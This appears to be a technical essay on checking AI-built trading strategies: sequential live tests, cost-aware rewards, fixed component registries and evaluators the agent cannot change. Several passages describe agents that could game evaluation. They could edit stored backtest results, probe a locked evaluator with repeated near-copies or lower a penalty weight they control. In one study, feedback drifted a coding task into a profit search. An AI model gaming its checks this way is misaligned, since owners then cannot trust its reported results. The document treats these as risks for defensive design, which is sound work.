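Suppose the owner accepts a 5 percent chance of approving a worthless strategy and wants a 90 percent chance of approving one that is as good as claimed. The owner approves the strategy if the score reaches 2.89 and rejects it if it falls to −2.25. The test takes an average of 4.8 years if the claim is true and 4.0 years if the strategy is worthless. A test with a single check at the end would need 8.6 years for the same error rates. If the claimed Sharpe ratio is 2, all these times fall to a quarter.

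If the true ratio is half the claimed one, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test can run for a long time before the maximum duration ends it. An owner who reaches that limit without an answer should keep the position small or close it, since the evidence doesn't justify more capital. Ending the test at the limit also lowers the chance of approving a good strategy.

Owners usually want a loss limit too, but a tight one rejects many good strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and an annual volatility of 10 percent has about a 37 percent chance of eventually falling 5 percent below its starting value, and about a 14 percent chance of falling 10 percent below it. Owners should therefore base the limit on what they can afford to lose, and shouldn't treat reaching it as proof that the strategy has no edge.

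Execution problems can justify stopping much sooner. If the measured cost per trade is reliably above the break-even cost, the owner can end the test within weeks.

### Edges that fade during the test

If an edge is shrinking, waiting for more evidence leaves less of it to trade. In *Certified Alpha Capacity*, Bonacorsi (2026) calculates how long an edge must last for its owner to verify it before it disappears. In the simplest version, the Sharpe ratio shrinks at a constant percentage rate, and its half-life is the time it takes to halve.

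Evidence accumulates in proportion to the square of the Sharpe ratio, so when the ratio has halved, each day provides a quarter as much evidence as at the start. Over its entire life, a fading edge provides as much evidence as an edge that stayed at its starting strength would in 0.72 half-lives. It takes the equivalent of 2.14 years at full strength to detect an edge that starts at a ratio of 2, so its half-life must be at least 2.14 / 0.72, or about 3 years. The table gives the minimum half-life in years, using the same error rates as the sequential test.

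| Starting Sharpe ratio | One strategy | Best of 100 strategies | Best of 1,000 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 37.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The figures for 100 and 1,000 strategies use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent error allowance equally among all the candidates.

At the minimum half-life, verifying the edge takes its whole life. If the edge lasts slightly longer, an early check can preserve much more of its value. Suppose the edge will provide the equivalent of 8.66 years of evidence at a constant Sharpe ratio of 1, and a single test needs 8.56. Testing only once leaves an average of 0.09 years of useful edge. Adding a check halfway leaves about 1.6 years, because a very strong early record can justify approval then. The owner has to plan this check in advance and divide the 5 percent error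 allowance between the two checks.

Bonacorsi also models competition and finds that when research is cheap, traders keep entering until an edge lasts barely long enough to verify. If real markets work this way, many remaining edges will be hard to confirm with live returns.

These results assume a simplified model in which the owner knows how fast the edge fades and how volatile the returns are. An owner who is unsure how the edge fades needs more evidence. In one example with two possible patterns of decay, a test that worked for both needed 13 percent more evidence than a test designed for either one alone. Bonacorsi's only test on market data measures funding payments in cryptocurrency futures, not trading profits. A score that combined the size and persistence of a payment predicted the next week's payments with a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for size alone.

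The table also assumes that the owner has no evidence when the live test starts. A sound backtest would shorten the wait, but the owner can't fully rely on it while doubting its prices, dates or costs.

A developer who finds many short-lived edges can test them as a group. Sixteen independent strategies with equal volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 each have a combined ratio of 4, which reduces the minimum half-life from twelve years to about nine months. Passing the test would be evidence that the group makes money, but it wouldn't show which of the sixteen strategies have a real edge.

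## Building the constraints into training and evaluation

The checks so far find errors in a finished strategy. A developer can prevent some of these errors by adding the missing requirement to the reward, to the set of actions the agent can take, or to an evaluator that the agent can't change.

If an owner wants an agent to trade no more than 20 percent of its capital a day, the developer can penalize every trade in the reward. This discourages heavy trading but still allows it whenever the forecast profit exceeds the penalty. The simulator can instead cut any order that would exceed the limit, so the agent never breaks it. Alternatively, the evaluator can reject any strategy that exceeded the limit in the backtest, which keeps the strategy out of use but does little to help the agent find a better one.

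### Trading costs in the reward

Zhang (2025), in *FR-LUX*, trains a reinforcement-learning policy on returns after costs. The reward for each period is

reward = portfolio return − κ × amount traded − market impact − penalty for large losses

where κ is the cost per unit traded. If κ is 10 basis points and the agent moves 10 percent of its capital from one stock to another, it trades 20 percent of its capital in total and loses 2 basis points of reward. Training therefore favours leaving holdings alone unless the expected gain from changing them covers the cost.

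FR-LUX also gives the policy information on whether volatility is high or low and whether trading is easy or difficult. Another term penalises each training update for changing the agent's trades too much. This makes training steadier but doesn't limit trading, because the term doesn't penalise an agent that already trades heavily for continuing to do so.

Zhang tested FR-LUX in four market conditions at five cost levels, from 0 to 50 basis points. It had a higher average Sharpe ratio than three standard portfolio rules and a reinforcement-learning agent that ignored costs, and its ratio fell least as costs rose. Its advantage over the other learning agent was modest. The 20 combinations are weaker evidence than 20 separate tests, because each market condition appears at all five cost levels. A small decline in the Sharpe ratio as costs rise also doesn't prove skill, since a portfolio that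 never trades would have no decline.

If the assumed cost is too low, the agent trades too much. Suppose it expects to gain 8 basis points from a trade before costs and was trained with a cost of 5. It makes the trade, and if the real cost is 10, it loses 2. An agent trained with a cost of 10 when the real cost is 5 would pass up a gain of 3.

Zhang proves a limit on the damage. If the assumed cost of any possible trade is wrong by at most δ per period, the policy's total return falls short of the best achievable by at most

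2δ / (1 − γ)

plus any loss from imperfect training. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next period's reward relative to this period's. With a γ of 0.99, a steady daily profit is worth 100 days of that profit in total. If the cost per unit is wrong by 5 basis points and the agent can trade up to twice its capital a day, δ is 10 basis points and the limit is 20 percent of capital. On the same scale, a strategy that earns 0.10 percent a day before costs makes only 10 percent, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a loss.

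Developers should therefore test the trained policy at costs it didn't train on. Zhang suggests varying them by 25 percent in each direction, a narrower range than the 4.1 to 10.3 basis points given for the $10 million strategy in the costs section.

Zhang also gives an upper bound on the average turnover of any policy, but some policies exceed it. With a γ of 0.99, a cost of 10 basis points and daily rewards between -5 and 5 percent, the bound is about 0.5 a day. An agent that moves all its money from one stock to another every day has a turnover of 2. If the owner needs a firm limit, the simulator has to enforce it.

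### Penalties and built-in constraints

Another study by Zhang, *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025), uses both a penalty and a built-in constraint. Zhang trains an agent to quote prices at which it will buy and sell options. The agent computes these prices from a formula for implied volatility and can adjust some of the formula's parameters.

The formula rules out butterfly arbitrage if volatility doesn't rise too fast at extreme strikes and a steepness parameter ψ stays between 0 and 2 / (1 + |ρ|), where ρ measures how lopsided the volatility curve is. When ρ is −0.6, the maximum for ψ is 1.25. The agent can output any number, but a smooth function maps it into the permitted range, so training can't push ψ past the limit. With a logistic function, for example, an output of 3 becomes 1.19 and an output of 30 becomes almost exactly 1.25.

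Zhang enforces the condition on expiry dates mainly through a penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when a call costs more than one with the same strike and a later expiry. In simulated markets, violations of this condition were zero to numerical accuracy, so a penalty can work.

Penalties did worse in the ghost-arbitrage experiment and in the tests by Kratsios and colleagues than they did with the options agent, probably in part because the options agent sets the prices that its penalty measures, while the ghost-arbitrage penalty did not depend on the agent's position. The options agent could also make only limited adjustments to its formula, so it may have had few chances to break the condition.

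Zhang's penalty has weaknesses that a built-in constraint avoids. It averages violations over a grid of prices, so a $1 violation at one of 200 points counts as half a cent, and it ignores strikes between the points. The agent can also adjust part of the penalty's weight, whereas in the standard method a separate rule raises the weight while violations continue. If training maximises the agent's reward after the penalty, it favours a low weight. Zhang limits this problem by keeping a base weight outside the agent's control.

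A built-in constraint suits a requirement that has no exceptions and the developer can state exactly, such as using only past data. It can reduce accuracy, as it did for the network that could produce only lawful prices. A charge or penalty is better for a trade-off, such as paying a wide spread, which is sometimes worthwhile. A needless ban on short selling would block even the most profitable short sales.

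### A registry of approved components

Blocking access to future data is a good candidate for a built-in constraint. In Gencay's system, the language model assembles a strategy from a registry of approved components instead of writing code. It might choose a stock's return over 252 days, combine it with other inputs through arithmetic and comparisons, and select one of five rules for turning the result into a portfolio. The model can delay an input by zero or more days but not by a negative number, so it can use yesterday's price but not tomorrow's. The registry does contain the oracle from the planted-leak experiment, but the model can't select it.

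The system checks each choice immediately and returns an error that the model can correct. With these checks, 99 of 100 proposals from GPT-4.1 were valid. In a run without these checks, where a model submitted whole strategies, all 60 proposals contained invalid names or settings. The system also executes every trade a day after its signal and sends every valid strategy through the program that records trials.

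If a formula's components don't use future data, the formula doesn't either. For example, if Wednesday's average uses prices from Monday to Wednesday, and a ranking uses Wednesday's averages, the ranking depends on nothing after Wednesday. The same reasoning applies to each step added to the formula.

This guarantee holds only if the components and their data are correct. If an approved "trailing" average accidentally includes the next day, every strategy that uses it has the same error. If the price file leaves out failed companies, so does every backtest. But a developer can examine one fixed set of components instead of new code for every strategy.

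### AQuA's sealed experiments

*AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar restrictions to two systems that use their own past results to choose new experiments. One searches for signals in cryptocurrency prices, and the other designs forecasting models for American stocks.

AQuA's developers describe a failure caused by a feature that divided trading volume so far by the full day's total. Suppose 2 million shares of a stock have traded by 11 a.m. The feature is 0.2 if the day's total turns out to be 10 million and 0.5 if it turns out to be 4 million. A low value therefore means that heavy trading is coming, often with a large price move.

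A language model reviewing the code may miss such an error because dividing by daily volume looks reasonable. In a system that learns from past experiments, the error can also spread, because the leak produces a high score, the system stores the experiment as a success, and later experiments copy it.

AQuA's agents can't write a feature like this. They submit either a formula made from approved operations or a change to a model's settings. A fixed program controls the data, features, dates and scoring. During the search, it returns only scores from a validation period. The stock system trains on 2010 to 2019, skips 2020 and reserves 2021 to 2025 for the final test.

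The resulting stock strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 in the final test, or 2.0 when every setting came only from earlier data. Both results are simulated and assume a trading cost of 2 basis points. At a turnover of 1 a day, each additional basis point would take about 2.5 percent of capital a year. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the test years out of the search depends partly on the operator's discipline, since someone with direct access to the data could look at them.

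The evidence from the cryptocurrency system is weaker. Its forecasts improved over successive searches, but they were scored on the same validation data that guided those searches, so some of the gain may be luck. The system also tests each signal in both directions and keeps the better one, so each signal counts as two trials.

### A narrower search

These restrictions limit the agent to strategies that its components can express. The 99 valid GPT-4.1 strategies used just 22 combinations of inputs. Gencay's main searches found no convincing strategy, but they excluded news and company accounts, so the result is not evidence about whether those sources contain useful signals.

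A registry can still express complicated rules. Before testing his own trading system on gold, Gencay rebuilt it from 84 connected components, including its price-pattern filters and its rules for holding a position. Every entry and exit condition matched that of the original program on every bar (one period of price data). Developers can also let an agent propose new components, as long as a person tests whether each one uses future data before adding it to the registry.

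### An evaluator the agent cannot change

An evaluator should compute every result itself from the agent's positions. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on quantitative research, had models choose strategies using backtest results stored in a folder they could edit, and it didn't rerun those backtests when it scored the models. A model could have changed a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 to 1.6. The benchmark also checked for look-ahead, the use of future data, only by searching logs and code. It didn't alter later prices to see whether earlier decisions changed. The paper therefore claims only to have found no evidence of look-ahead.

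Some systems put another check between the agent and the simulated market. *TradeArena*, the test system in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), can shrink or block an order before it fills. If an agent tries to put 40 percent of its capital in one stock and the limit is 10 percent, the system can cut the order to 10 percent. It records both the decision and the order, so the owner can see how often the agent relies on the limit. The check controls risk but can't detect whether the signal behind an order used future data.

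Locking the evaluator doesn't correct its assumptions. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) describes a way to test them by running twelve strategies on the same price paths under six sets of rules for filling orders. If the best strategy changes with the rules, the ranking depends on an assumption that the developer still has to justify.

An agent can also exploit a locked evaluator by making repeated attempts, since each score reveals a little about the validation data. If the search uses a threshold to screen out lucky results, the agent can exploit that too when submitting near-copies of a strategy lowers the threshold. The developer therefore needs a final test whose results never return to the agent.

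### What published studies report

Readers often can't tell whether a study met these requirements. In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) examined 30 language-model trading studies. According to Gencay, they found that the studies described their systems more consistently than they described the assumptions needed to judge the results.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies in more detail. The table shows how many documented each requirement, leaving out studies to which the requirement didn't apply.

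| Requirement | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| When information arrived and orders filled | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model could have memorized | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the assets were chosen | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection among versions, and repeated runs | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in different market conditions | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The 6 in the last row comes from the table in Xu and colleagues' study, but the figure in the study's text is 4. Xu and colleagues chose the studies they reviewed to compare different designs, so the counts aren't estimates of how common these gaps are in the field. They also judged what those studies reported and didn't rerun the systems.

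*Agentic Trading* found better disclosure, with 47 of 80 studies reporting trading costs. Much of the difference is probably because Xu and colleagues counted a study as fully documented only if every relevant experiment included a commission and at least one other cost. A study that charges a flat 5 basis points can therefore count as reporting costs in *Agentic Trading* but as incomplete in Xu and colleagues' audit.

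In *Agentic Trading*, Xia and colleagues found that 48 of the 61 studies in the later batch reported how they split their data by time, compared with 2 of 19 in the earlier batch. The share that explained how orders fill was almost the same, at 59 percent in the later batch and 58 percent in the earlier one. The researchers also graded how easily others could reproduce each study, and they lowered the grade of one system, Alpha², because its official repository contained pseudocode instead of runnable code.

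Ignoring costs or using information from the test period can affect backtest results. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a team of language-model agents, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. FinMem, another agent, used the risk setting that earned the most in the test period. FinCon included only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so the choice of stocks depended partly on news coverage from the test period.

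They also explain how to count trials when a language model gives different answers each time. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions, and five runs of each make 60 results. A developer who picks the version with the best average chooses among 12, but one who picks the best single run chooses among 60. With one year of data and independent results, luck alone would produce a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 among 12 and 2.3 among 60.

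### Whether the code follows the strategy

Even a well-documented strategy may differ from the program that tests it. *SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 language models written rules for 12 strategies. Each model had to summarize the rules, write the program and record its decisions. Automatic checks then tested whether the program ran, gave the same trades each time, avoided using future data and kept complete records.

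Three models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3) passed every check on all 12 strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced readable output for all 12 but complete records for only a third. The study reports that 62 percent of programs passed every check, although its tables don't quite match that figure. Complicated strategies failed more often than simple ones.

Some programs used future data because of a single wrong sign. In a common Python library, shift(1) puts yesterday's value in today's row, while shift(−1) puts tomorrow's value there.

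A program can pass these checks and still trade a different strategy. Cao and colleagues had other language models judge whether each summary matched the written rules, and compared trades on small test cases when models revised their programs. A developer can write such cases by hand. Suppose the rule is to buy at the next open when the two-day average closing price rises above the three-day average. If the closes are $10, $10, $10 and $13, the averages on the fourth day are $11.50 and $11.00, so the program should buy at the open on the fifth day. If it buys at the open on the fourth day, it is using that day's closing price before the price exists.

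The study also shows how feedback can turn a programming task into a search for profit. Three models repeatedly revised a strategy that bets on prices returning to their average. After the first revision, GPT-5.2's program made 16 trades and earned 11 percent. After the second, all three programs made one trade each and lost 4.6 percent. The developers then asked for a higher Sharpe ratio, and all three programs made 12 trades each and earned 22 percent.

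The strategy's rules were supposed to stay the same, and bug fixes alone may not explain such large changes. The feedback included results from the test data, so the final return is no longer an independent test. The three programs were identical by the end, so their agreement is weak evidence that the code was right. The profit tests used short samples and excluded trading costs, so they don't show whether the strategy makes money.

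### The checks in working order

Each check assumes that the earlier ones have removed their errors.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Written rules and hand-worked cases | A program that trades a different strategy | A bad strategy, correctly programmed |
| Prices | Volumes, quotes and exact times | Stale prices and bid-ask bounce | Prices that stay stale longer than the test's delay |
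| Information | Raw data with the date each item became available, and any language model's training cutoff | Look-ahead | Errors already in the raw file |
| Costs | Spreads, fees, borrowing costs and planned capital | Profits too small to collect | Market impact at sizes nobody has tried |
| No-arbitrage | Prices of all related assets | Profits from inconsistent simulated prices | Prices that are consistent but wrong |
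| Number of trials | Returns of every version tried | Luck in the search | Errors that all versions share |
| Under-specification | Retrained copies and altered data | Dependence on arbitrary choices | A false pattern that every copy learned |
| New data | A frozen strategy and time | Tuning to past data, memorized outcomes and, with real orders, false fills | Weak edges, unless the test lasts years |

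Suppose a developer trains 40 versions of a model that buys stocks after a weekly fall and shorts stocks after a rise. The best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.4 over ten years, before costs. Its daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8 percent, and its turnover is 0.5 a day.

The program matches the hand-worked cases. The developer then finds that some of the profit comes from filling orders at the closing prices of stocks that hadn't traded that day. Filling them at the next actual trade lowers the Sharpe ratio to 1.7. One feature also divides volume by its average over the whole file, and the list of stocks leaves out companies that failed. Correcting both lowers the ratio to 1.3, which corresponds to an average return of about 0.066 percent a day.

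At 5 basis points per unit traded, trading costs reduce the daily return by 0.025 percentage points and lower the Sharpe ratio to 0.8. The strategy uses real stock prices and no learned simulator, so the no-arbitrage check leads to no corrections.

The corrections might have changed which version is best, so the developer reruns all 40 with them. The original winner still comes first. With ten years of data, the best of 40 worthless strategies would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.69. Measured against that benchmark, the winner's Deflated Sharpe Ratio is 0.64, well short of 0.95. If trading cost only 3 basis points, it would be 0.84, which is still too low. The uncorrected Sharpe ratio of 2.4 would have produced a Deflated Sharpe Ratio above 0.999.

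Retraining the model with 20 seeds gives similar holdings and ratios between 0.6 and 0.9, so the result doesn't depend much on the seed. But a live test of a claimed ratio of 0.8 would take about seven and a half years on average if the claim were true. If true ratios among such strategies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate for this one is about 0.4, roughly the long-run ratio of the American stock market.

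The owner decides not to invest. Paper trading the frozen strategy costs little, so the developer continues it until a review date they set in advance.
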